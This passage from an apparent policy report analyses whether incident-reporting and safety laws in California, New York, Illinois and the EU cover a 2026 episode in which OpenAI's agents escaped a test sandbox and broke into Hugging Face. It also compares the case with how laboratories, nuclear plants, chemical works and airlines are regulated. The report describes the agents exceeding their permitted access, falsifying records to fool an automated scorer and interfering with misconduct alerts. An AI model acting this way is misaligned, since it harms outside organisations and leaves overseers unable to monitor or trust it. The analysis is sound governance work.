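The clause on weights doesn't cover the break-in because it applies only when someone is hurt. OpenAI's agents took control of machines in one of its research clusters, but nobody has reported an injury, so it doesn't matter whether the agents could have reached any weights. Under the same requirement, a developer wouldn't have to report a foreign government's theft of its best model, as long as nobody was hurt.

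The agents' conduct fits the catastrophe clause fairly well, since the clause covers a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight" and a model that evades its developer's control. But the harm was far too small to qualify. There were no deaths, and nothing suggests that investigating the attack and rebuilding the servers cost close to $1 billion. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count towards the total.

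A lawyer for the state could reply that a catastrophic risk had materialised on a smaller scale, since the agents had enough access to do much more damage. A court would probably reject this, because the statute defines a catastrophic risk as one of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses, and neither happened.

The loss-of-control clause applies only if someone dies or is physically hurt. OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents, but the clause does not apply because nobody was hurt. A developer would have to report an agent that disabled a hospital's booking system if a patient was injured as a result, but this clause would not require it to report an agent that copied a million patients' records without hurting anyone.

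The remaining clause covers deception and requires no injury. Breaking out of a sandbox through a software flaw isn't necessarily deceptive, but some of the agents also falsified their records, apparently to fool the test's automatic scorer. Many agents believed the scorer checked their methods. If the ones that falsified records believed this too, they were trying to get past one of the company's checks by deception, which comes close to subverting its monitoring.

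The exception for evaluations probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because it covers only an evaluation designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test hacking ability, not to see whether agents would deceive the company. If the exception had covered every evaluation, it would have excluded the Hugging Face and Anthropic break-ins.

The state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and SB 53 gives no baseline for measuring the increase. Falsified records look more serious when the agents were attacking another company than when they were filling in a spreadsheet, so there is an argument for reporting the deception. But that argument depends on the falsified records, with the attack on Hugging Face only as context.

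OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had interfered with its misconduct alerts. This case may fit the clause better because the alerts were part of the company's monitoring. It would still qualify only if the agents had used deception and the case showed the required increase in risk.

If the July incident qualified, and the deadline ran from 20 July, when OpenAI realised its models were responsible, the company had until 4 August to report it. Its public statement of 21 July would not have replaced a report to the state. Outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed one, because these reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The state's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027.

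The clause on stolen weights in SB 53's whistleblower protections is wider than the one in its reporting rules because it also covers damage to property. The wider clause helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't change what a company must report.

California brought both of its November claims against OpenAI under older laws. One of them, the Unfair Competition Law, covers unlawful business practices, so the state might still use a breach of SB 53 to support that claim. But it doesn't have to prove that the break-in was a critical safety incident to argue that OpenAI's conduct was unfair.

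### New York's shorter deadline

New York copied most of California's law, including the definition of a critical safety incident, so the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leaves out the same break-ins. But it makes developers report sooner. Under the Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72-hour period can begin as soon as a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't put off its report until it has finished investigating.

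The Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports, and developers pay for its work. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names its owners and the people officials can contact.

New York's law applies only to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A commercial model will almost always meet that condition because it has customers there. A model used only inside the company may not, if the developers and computers are all in California. The law could therefore not cover the models that are hardest for outsiders to observe.

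One provision preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. A company might try to blame an unpredictable model, though the provision doesn't make that a good defence. The Act also leaves the company's duties under other laws in place.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law left out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. State officials will therefore depend heavily on what developers choose to tell them.

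### What an auditor would examine

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies this requirement as the main difference between SB 315 and the laws in California and New York. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings.

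The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as SB 315 is formally called, gives the auditor access to all the material reasonably needed for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive papers on its premises and may forbid copying. The auditor then has to report on:

- whether the company substantially complied with the duties on frameworks, transparency and truthful statements
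- any material departures from those duties, and the company's reasons for them
- the company's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to run them and given them enough authority

The last item is the most relevant to organisational failures. If an auditor had visited OpenAI after the break-in, they could have asked who had the power to stop an evaluation on 27 June, who approved the restart on 7 July, and whether either decision followed the company's framework. The researchers who examined the agents in August had no mandate to investigate those decisions.

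But the auditor would check compliance with a framework that the company wrote. If the company promised little about sandboxes, a badly isolated test might not breach the framework. The law requires auditors to have access to experts in the safety of frontier models but doesn't mention experts in network security. An annual audit would also come too late to stop a company from rebuilding a compromised service in six hours and carrying on.

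The compulsory audit doesn't cover incident reporting, because that is in a separate section of the Act. The auditor would still see how the company plans to identify and respond to incidents, since the framework has to cover that. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a summary.

California has begun to build a voluntary system instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which preceded SB 53, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with outside evaluation as one of its main tools. SB 53 requires companies to publish information but does not make verification compulsory.

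The governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law provides for independent verification organisations to assess AI systems and models. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

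These laws may make it easier to find a competent auditor, and a developer might hire one to reassure its customers or insurers, but a company with something to hide can choose not to. An assessment of a model could also miss a badly run on-call desk, unless the working groups that SB 813 sets up include company practice in their standards.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue for the developer. Developers of these models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act's preamble connects this duty mainly with leaks, theft and unauthorised access.

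Containment comes under a separate duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise while the company is developing the model. This duty is broader than the American provisions because it sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. It is also vaguer, and the Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed it. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to assess the risk of losing control of a model. They must also set a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to withstand, taking the model's abilities into account.

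The chapter treats the model as a possible insider threat. It recommends sandboxes to stop a model from copying its own weights to outside computers. This brings containment into the security rules but covers only part of the problem, because OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face while the weights stayed on OpenAI's computers.

The Code also sets deadlines for a first report to the Commission's AI Office:

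| Type of incident | Deadline after learning that the model was involved |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the loss of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These categories fit the Hugging Face break-in much better than California's, because a serious breach counts even if nobody is injured. On that reading, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report it. It is less clear whether the Australian break-in would count, because the Act deals with risks in the European Union. Even a prompt report would have gone to officials in Brussels, so the Australian agency still wouldn't have known to change its passwords.

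### Models that never reach the market

It isn't clear that any of Europe's duties apply to a model that a company never sells. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI says it never intended to release the prototype that carried out most of the attack, so it could argue that the Act never covered the prototype.

The exclusion has an exception for "testing in real-world conditions", but that exception probably doesn't cover an agent that escapes from a laboratory. The Act uses the phrase for planned trials of a system's intended purpose outside the laboratory.

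Two other arguments for applying the Act are better. First, the Act requires developers to deal with risks that come from development, and that duty would achieve little if it began only at release. Second, in guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission took the view that a model's life begins with its first large training run, and that later versions built on that run belong to the same model. If OpenAI built the prototype on the same run as a model it sells in Europe, the Act might cover the prototype too. But courts don't have to follow the guidelines, and this argument fails if the prototype came from a separate run.

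Under the preamble, a developer can also be treated as having put a model on the market if it uses the model internally in a process essential to a product it sells. This might cover a model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot, but is less likely to cover a research prototype with a handful of users.

A regulator could more easily investigate the part GPT-5.6 Sol's agents played in the attack, even if it had no authority over the prototype. OpenAI sells Sol, and reducing the model's refusals for a test would hardly make it a new model.

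Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had powers to enforce these requirements. It can require a developer to hand over documents and information about its security practices, and fine the company for an incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers aren't enough, it can arrange its own evaluation of the model. It can also order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. If the model was never on the market, withdrawing it is no use, but an order to improve containment might help.

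The Commission can fine a developer that has broken the rules intentionally or negligently. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million. A fine for the Hugging Face break-in itself would be hard to defend, because the break-in happened three weeks before the Commission's power to impose fines took effect. The Commission could more easily act over poor practices that continued after that date.

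### When a company's own promises become law

In July, several AI safety experts argued that OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). OpenAI promised in the framework that at the "Critical" level it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

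A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the model behind the break-in looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, agreed that it did on a plain reading, noting that the model had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. OpenAI didn't answer the question and said it would publish a technical report.

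Johnson also acknowledged that OpenAI might dispute this. It could argue that the flaws the agents used may not have covered every level of severity, and that the definition might require a model to take over the core of a computer's operating system. It could also argue that Hugging Face was not especially well defended, because it had flaws of its own and users had left credentials exposed.

Another difficulty is that the framework's threshold concerns what a model can do, but hundreds of agents carried out the attack, and the outside researchers doubted that one could have managed it alone. If the threshold means one agent working alone, the break-in is weaker evidence that OpenAI had crossed it. If it includes everything that copies of the model can do together, the critics have a strong case. A safety policy for agents ought to settle in advance which meaning applies.

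Under SB 53, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" now faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Nolan describes the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment, which was true of such documents when companies first wrote them. If it is part of the framework that OpenAI publishes under SB 53, California's attorney general can enforce the promise to halt development. If OpenAI uses a separate document to comply with SB 53, only the promises in that document are enforceable under the law.

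The attorney general would have to prove that a model had crossed the threshold and that OpenAI had continued anyway. A judge would have to interpret phrases such as "of all severity levels", which OpenAI's researchers wrote for their own use. A court struck down the FTC's order against LabMD because its wording was too vague, and a vague safety framework could be hard to enforce for the same reason.

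The rule also encourages companies to write vague commitments. The state can hold a developer to a precise promise, so developers' lawyers will prefer general language that leaves plenty of discretion. SB 53 limits this only a little. A developer must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification, but it may still weaken the framework.

In February, critics said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without some of the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model combined high cyber ability with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said this model lacked. Johnson told Nolan that the model in the July attack clearly had both abilities. He reads the framework as requiring OpenAI to protect against misalignment inside the company even if nobody could prove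 that the model was at the Critical level.

That promise may be more useful to enforce than the promise to halt. Before the break-in, there was much less evidence that a model had reached the Critical level, so a duty to halt at that level might have prevented only the next attack. Safeguards for models that work on their own for days should have been in place before the break-in.

The penalties are small for the companies they cover. The American laws' main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of that. A developer could decide that a delay would cost more than the fine. Bad publicity, or a court finding that customers and investors could cite, might worry it more. All three state laws penalise only large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report critical safety incidents but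 faces no penalty under those laws if it doesn't.

### Theft and attacks on outsiders

All four laws deal more directly with the theft of a model than with a model that attacks someone else. They single out the protection of weights or of the model itself, but cover containment mainly through broader duties to manage risk. In the three American states, those duties concern only catastrophes. A state official can ask to see a company's policy on securing weights, but would have to connect a badly built sandbox with 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses before the law clearly required a policy on sandboxing.

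Timing partly explains the difference. Legislators wrote these laws before the break-ins of 2026, when it was easier to imagine a stolen model in the hands of a hostile government. Bommasani and colleagues discussed incident reporting mainly as a way to monitor AI after its release. SB 53 went further by covering internal use. Its drafters clearly foresaw that a model might evade control, but they seem to have had a disaster in mind rather than the series of smaller intrusions that occurred in 2026.

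Incident-reporting rules in the American states don't require a developer to report stolen weights unless someone is hurt, but they may require it to report a model that deceives the company without hurting anyone. Neither provision covers an attack on an outside organisation if no one is injured and the developer isn't deceived. Europe's Code covers such an attack more clearly, if the Act applies to the model.

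## How do other hazardous industries regulate the organisation and the hazard?

AI laws are new, but governments have regulated laboratories, nuclear plants, chemical works and airlines for decades. The rules in all four industries cover both the hazard and the organisation. The hazard usually determines which organisations the rules apply to, and many of the duties concern how those organisations are managed.

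| Industry in the US | What brings an organisation under the rules | Main duties | What prompted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories with the most dangerous pathogens | Holding an organism or toxin on a government list | Register, screen staff, report releases | A fraudulent purchase of plague bacteria in 1995 and the anthrax letters of 2001 |
| Nuclear power | Building or running a reactor | Obtain a licence, train operators, admit resident inspectors | Fear of a reactor accident, then Three Mile Island in 1979 |
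| Chemical plants | Holding more than a set quantity of a listed chemical | Analyse hazards, write and follow procedures, audit compliance | Bhopal in 1984 and other releases |
| Airlines | Carrying passengers | Fly approved types of aircraft, hold an operating certificate, run a safety management system | A long series of crashes |

### Laboratories and their containment levels

Laboratories match their precautions to the pathogen's properties, the severity of the disease and the countermeasures available, according to the House of Commons Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee's *Sixth Report* (2008). American guidance sets four biosafety levels, each of which adds to the one below:

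- Level 1 covers organisms that don't normally make healthy adults ill. Staff can work on an open bench.
- Level 2 covers moderate hazards such as salmonella. The laboratory restricts access, and staff use safety cabinets for work that might throw droplets into the air.
- Level 3 covers organisms that can cause serious disease when someone inhales them, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Air flows inwards, and people enter through two sets of doors.
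- Level 4 covers organisms such as the Ebola virus, which are often fatal and hard to treat. Staff wear suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets, and they decontaminate everything that leaves.

The task matters too. Growing a bacterium in large volumes may need more protection than identifying it in a blood sample.

Lawmakers and regulators also have to decide which harms count. Foot-and-mouth virus rarely infects people, but Britain puts it in the highest category for animal pathogens because an outbreak can devastate farming. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, only mass casualties and billion-dollar losses count as catastrophic.

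The US select agent programme registers institutions together with the dangerous organisms and toxins they hold. Congress ordered controls on transfers after an Ohio man obtained plague bacteria by post under false pretences in 1995. After the anthrax letters, Congress extended the controls to anyone who possesses or uses a listed organism or toxin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the programme. An institution's registration specifies which agents it holds, where, and for what work. The FBI screens everyone who will have access, and the institution must name an official who is responsible for compliance.

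A registered laboratory must immediately report a release beyond its primary barriers, even if nobody falls ill. Under a similar duty, OpenAI would have had to report in May 2026, when a team noticed agents going online without permission.

Registration doesn't guarantee careful work. In 2014, staff at one of the CDC's own laboratories sent colleagues anthrax that they wrongly believed they had killed, potentially exposing dozens of people.

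### The leak at Pirbright

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease appeared on a farm near Pirbright, in Surrey. Two organisations handled the virus under government licences on a shared site in Pirbright. The publicly funded Institute for Animal Health used small amounts for research, and the company Merial grew it in 6,000-litre batches to make vaccine. Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, had "very little doubt" that the virus came from one of the two.

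The weak point was probably a drain. Inspectors found no fault in the laboratories' air pressure or exhaust filters. Merial treated its liquid waste with citric acid, which kills most but not necessarily all of the virus. The waste then ran through pipes to a plant shared with the Institute, where caustic soda was meant to kill the rest. Merial's site director thought that as much as 10 per cent of the virus might remain in the debris from each batch. Spratt calculated that even if the acid destroyed 99.99 per cent of that, two batches in July would have sent about a billion infectious units into the pipes.

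The pipes therefore had to be as secure as the laboratories. Some were about 50 years old, with misaligned joints and tree roots growing into them, and one manhole could overflow. The most likely route, though unproven, is that heavy rain around 20 July brought the virus to the surface and builders' vehicles then carried contaminated soil off the site. Genetic tests couldn't show which organisation the virus came from, because the outbreak strain differed from Merial's at five positions and from the Institute's at six.

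From 2003 the Institute, Merial, the research council that funded the Institute and the environment department, Defra, exchanged letters about replacing the pipes. Progress stalled over the cost, the specification and how much of the pipework was Merial's responsibility, since it ran across the Institute's land. A plan to rebuild the whole site caused further delay. After the outbreak, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, found that Merial had met its duty to pre-treat the waste, according to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007). The licence was stricter and required any chemical treatment to leave the virus no longer infectious. Yet Defra had told Merial in 2004 that it still regarded the treated waste as potentially contaminated.

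The Institute's biological safety officer didn't know that Merial expected live virus in the drain. Merial's site director was also its lead safety officer, which gave him a possible conflict between safety and sales. Defra also had a conflict, because it licensed and inspected the laboratories while paying for about 65 per cent of the Institute's work at Pirbright.

The government moved inspection in England from Defra to the HSE, and a new order strengthened inspectors' powers from April 2008. In its response to Parliament, published as the House of Commons Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee's *Ninth Special Report*, the government also planned a single set of rules for human and animal pathogens. These would require laboratories to get approval before starting work at the two highest containment levels and to report near misses with animal pathogens. The government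 agreed that it needs to be completely clear who is responsible for biosecurity at every shared site.

Pirbright was an organisational failure by the causal test, because the virus behaved as it normally does. The reforms accordingly dealt with inspection, approval and responsibility. OpenAI's package service was somewhat like the drain at Pirbright, because it was a shared connection that led out of otherwise well-guarded spaces. A rule that covered only the sandboxes would not have applied to the package service.

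### What changed after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency supply. About half the reactor's core melted.

President Carter appointed a commission chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Kemeny said the commission had found "one of the most horrendous 'people problems'" its members had ever met, as quoted in MIT Technology Review. A manufacturer's head of training proudly told the commission that his most important improvement was banning engineers from teaching operators, because nobody could understand the engineers. The commission concluded unanimously that people and attitudes had to change, both in the industry and at its regulator.

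The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it neglected overall safety. If a problem affected several plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and license each plant without solving it. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Three Mile Island* (1980) that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had considered most of them unimportant.

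The NRC then required better training, more qualified staff on each shift, redesigned control rooms and stronger emergency plans. It based inspectors permanently at the plants and set up an office to study minor events for signs of a larger problem.

Within months the industry also founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams include experienced staff from other companies, who spend days watching how people run a plant. INPO keeps its reports confidential but gives each plant a rating, which chief executives see and the industry's mutual insurer uses when it sets premiums. The companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because another accident at any plant could have ended nuclear power everywhere.

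Peer pressure from INPO seems to have worked best when a regulator could close the plant. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty, and the company's top executives left after INPO sent the company's board a damning letter. Even together, the two bodies missed problems such as the one at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid.

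An AI equivalent of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would be easy to set up because there are so few frontier developers. But its inspectors would come from direct competitors, and the public would see little of what they found.

Nuclear operators also have to show that a plant is acceptably safe before they run it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that AI developers make a similar written case before large training runs, which might eventually lead to official approval of each run. OpenAI faced no such outside requirement when it restarted its tests on 7 July.

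### Chemical plants and the companies' own plans

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a process-safety standard to protect workers in 1992, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a similar rule to protect the public in 1996. The workers' standard applies to a plant that holds a threshold quantity of a listed chemical or makes explosives, according to OSHA's *Process Safety Management Rulemaking*.

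These management-based rules require a company to work out what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures, train its staff in them and arrange an audit every three years. The EPA's version lists the situations the procedures must cover, including emergency shutdown and the start-up that follows. A comparable rule would have required OpenAI to have a written procedure for restarting tests after a compromise.

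In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based rules suit problems where the government can't easily measure the result, and where companies differ too much, or change too fast, for one set of technical requirements. Containment at AI developers meets both conditions. An inspector can't measure a break-in that hasn't happened, and a list of approved precautions would soon be out of date.

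Coglianese and Lazer also work out what a regulator has to enforce. Let C be the cost of planning and M the company's own gain from carrying out the plan. The company learns M only by planning, and E(M) is the gain it expects beforehand.

| Before planning | After planning | What the regulator must require |
|---|---|---|
| E(M) is more than C | M is positive | Nothing |
| E(M) is less than C | M is positive | Planning |
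| E(M) is more than C | M is negative | Carrying out the plan |
| E(M) is less than C | M is negative | Both |

Suppose a developer sees a 10 per cent chance that a containment review will save it $1 million, and otherwise expects to gain nothing. Its expected gain is $100,000, so it won't voluntarily pay $300,000 for the review. Suppose also that the review would recommend a change that costs the developer $2 million and spares outsiders $10 million in losses. The developer won't make that change voluntarily either, so the regulator must require both the review and the change.

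The expected penalty for ignoring the plan would also have to exceed $2 million. A single $1 million fine, the maximum per violation under SB 53, would be cheaper than compliance even if the state were certain to catch the company. If the law punished only companies that ignored their own plans, developers would have a reason not to look for costly problems.

### When plans turn into paperwork

Food safety provides the best evidence of how management-based rules weaken over time. From the late 1990s, American meat plants had to identify and control their own contamination risks. When officials reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, they found significant violations at 44, and 42 of those had incomplete hazard analyses.

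Inspectors were at these plants continuously, but they were trained to examine carcasses by sight and smell. They could check whether staff followed a plan but couldn't judge whether the plan was adequate. Two large inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. Inspectors visited fish processors once a year, and about half the time the production line chosen for inspection wasn't running, so they read documents instead.

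Coglianese and Lazer point out that a company has little reason to write down a hazard that an inspector wouldn't find, especially if it is expensive to fix. The rule relies on the company's superior knowledge, which also lets the company hide hazards. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises work by Jonas Schuett, who similarly worries that AI developers are tempted to comply superficially because pausing development costs so much. He recommends internal auditors to check them.

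The rules may still have worked, at least partly. Salmonella in meat fell by roughly 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001. In the chemical industry, damage claims fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1997. But that decade began five years before OSHA's standard, and none of these figures has a comparison group. That matters because places without a rule may improve too. In Massachusetts, which had a planning law on toxic chemicals, emissions fell by 87 per cent in the 1990s, but many neighbouring states without such a law also did better than average.

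Frontier AI has an advantage over these industries because it has few developers. OSHA's standard covers more than 25,000 sites, far too many for officials to approve every plan in advance. The United States has five to ten frontier developers, so a regulator could read each containment plan before tests began if it could hire people who understood the plans.

Lists of hazards can also be incomplete. In 2013 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. The chemical was on neither agency's list. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents but doesn't regulate companies, says in its *Process Safety Management Fact Sheet* that more must be done to protect workers and the public.

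The rules are also politically fragile. The EPA made major revisions to its rule in 2017, 2019 and 2024, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), and many of the 2017 changes never took effect. In February 2026 the agency proposed further changes in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), including to the duty to analyse safer technologies. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) forecast a final version by the end of the year.

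### Air crashes: separating cause from blame

The Federal Aviation Administration approves both the design of an aircraft and the airline that flies it. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body, investigates crashes. Congress made the board fully independent in 1974 so that it could criticise the government's transport agencies.

The NTSB can demand documents and testimony, but it can't fine anyone or change a rule. It determines the probable cause of an accident, publishes its findings and makes recommendations. The FAA has 90 days to respond and may refuse to adopt them. Lawyers can't use the board's conclusion about cause as evidence in a claim for damages, which makes it easier for airlines and manufacturers to help the investigators. Courts can still decide who was at fault, using other evidence.

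METR's proposal for independent investigations of AI incidents resembles this system, but without a statute, its investigators would still need the developer's permission for access.

Aviation also learns from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain and killed all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report such events confidentially to NASA, which isn't their regulator, and those who do can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. With a similar channel between AI developers, others might have learned what OpenAI's team saw in May.

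The separation between companies and regulators can break down. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) give the example of Boeing's 737 MAX in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and FAA managers overruled engineers who raised concerns. The aircraft had software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Barkett and colleagues see the same danger in AI, where developers write the safety policies, carry out the tests and decide whether they have passed.

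### Can good organisation prevent accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better management could be enough to prevent serious accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that they are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can follow at the time. Tight coupling means that one failure quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to step in. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely brings down another. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and adding safety devices can make it more complex.

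Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to defy this, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that people in these "high-reliability" organisations trained constantly, checked each other's work and let whoever knew most about a problem decide, so that even a junior sailor on a carrier's deck could stop a landing.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the safety record of American nuclear weapons. He found many near-accidents, and his conclusions were closer to Perrow's. In 1968, for example, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Greenland. It had been keeping watch on an early-warning radar station as a back-up, a safety measure that created a new danger.

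Both theories are hard to disprove, because Perrow's followers can say that a safe system hasn't had its accident yet, and their opponents can say that an organisation that has an accident wasn't highly reliable.

The two theories favour different rules. If the Berkeley group is right, a law should make sure that staff rehearse emergencies, report small problems and have the authority to stop a test. If Perrow is right, this will help but accidents will continue, so developers should also simplify the system and make its parts less tightly linked. They could run fewer agents at once, give each test its own services and slow any action that affects other networks. Where an accident could be catastrophic, Perrow thought it might be better to give up the technology.

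The Hugging Face break-in gives some support to both. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had a warning and time to act on it, and better organisation prevents failures of that kind. Two weeks later the attack spread through Hugging Face's systems within hours, before anyone at OpenAI noticed. But OpenAI couldn't use Perrow's theory as an excuse, since he excluded Bhopal from his normal accidents on the grounds that the plant was so badly run.

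### How people get used to warnings

Barkett and colleagues offer a third explanation, which they take from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals on the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came home safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. By the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. It doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith, since the managers believed the launch was safe.

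Barkett and colleagues think AI developers are prone to the same drift, because they face intense competition and treat past success as proof of safety. A company could then complete every safety procedure and still be heading for an accident, so a law that only added procedures might achieve little. They recommend giving safety staff the power to halt work and independence from commercial managers, and answering every safety objection in writing.

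The paper admits that it has no proof. Its cases are three famous disasters, so they can show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. A company that loosens its safety policy may be drifting, or it may have learned that a precaution was useless. The paper suggests checking whether such changes tend to follow new safety evidence or a competitor's release.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule directly addresses the *Challenger* problem by putting the burden of proof back on whoever wants to continue a test after a severe alarm.

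### Where the comparison fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers who borrow from nuclear safety regulation are quite optimistic that it can be adapted to AI. Some of it can, but careful drafting will not remove every difference between the two industries.

A laboratory that passed its inspection last year is probably still adequate for the same virus, because a pathogen does not look for weak points in its containment. The virus at Pirbright escaped through a leaking pipe, and heavy rain and a muddy lorry probably contributed. But a sandbox needs a new inspection for each more capable model, because AI agents search for gaps and share what they find.

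AI also has no settled scale of hazard. Biologists know roughly how a familiar virus spreads and whom it kills, and the weight of chlorine in a tank is a good guide to how many people a leak could poison. The computing power used to train a model is a much poorer guide to what the model could do. The danger also depends on the model's tools, its instructions and how many copies are working together. Developers set their own danger thresholds, in terms that are open to dispute.

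Laboratories can partly address this by handling an unidentified organism under stricter conditions until they know what it is. A developer could do the same with each new model and relax its containment only after testing. But the tests would then have to take place under the strictest conditions, making them slow and expensive.

There is also less experience to draw on with AI, because developers have no record comparable to the chemical industry's. The EPA's rule required chemical plants to file five-year accident histories, which *Drivers of accident preparedness and safety* used to make a preliminary assessment of the rule.

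In some ways AI should be easier to regulate than these older industries. Developers can log almost everything an agent does, and they can switch off a computer much faster than a plant operator can cool a reactor. But the logs are useful only if someone reads them, and OpenAI took nine days to find and shut down every version of its prototype.

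## What new rules are proposed, and which failure would each prevent?

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by 4 December 2026. Developers have made promises to the White House, and politicians have written at least a dozen competing bills and frameworks. Many of these respond to the summer's break-ins, the largest of which was the attack on Hugging Face. We can judge each proposal by whether it would have applied to the internal-only prototype that carried out most of that attack and, if so, at what point between May and July it would have changed what happened.

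### Promises to the White House

In June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". Developers can refuse, but *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) says the order still went further than any earlier federal intervention in the industry. The order would not have applied to the prototype, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

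The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, covers training as well as release. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board

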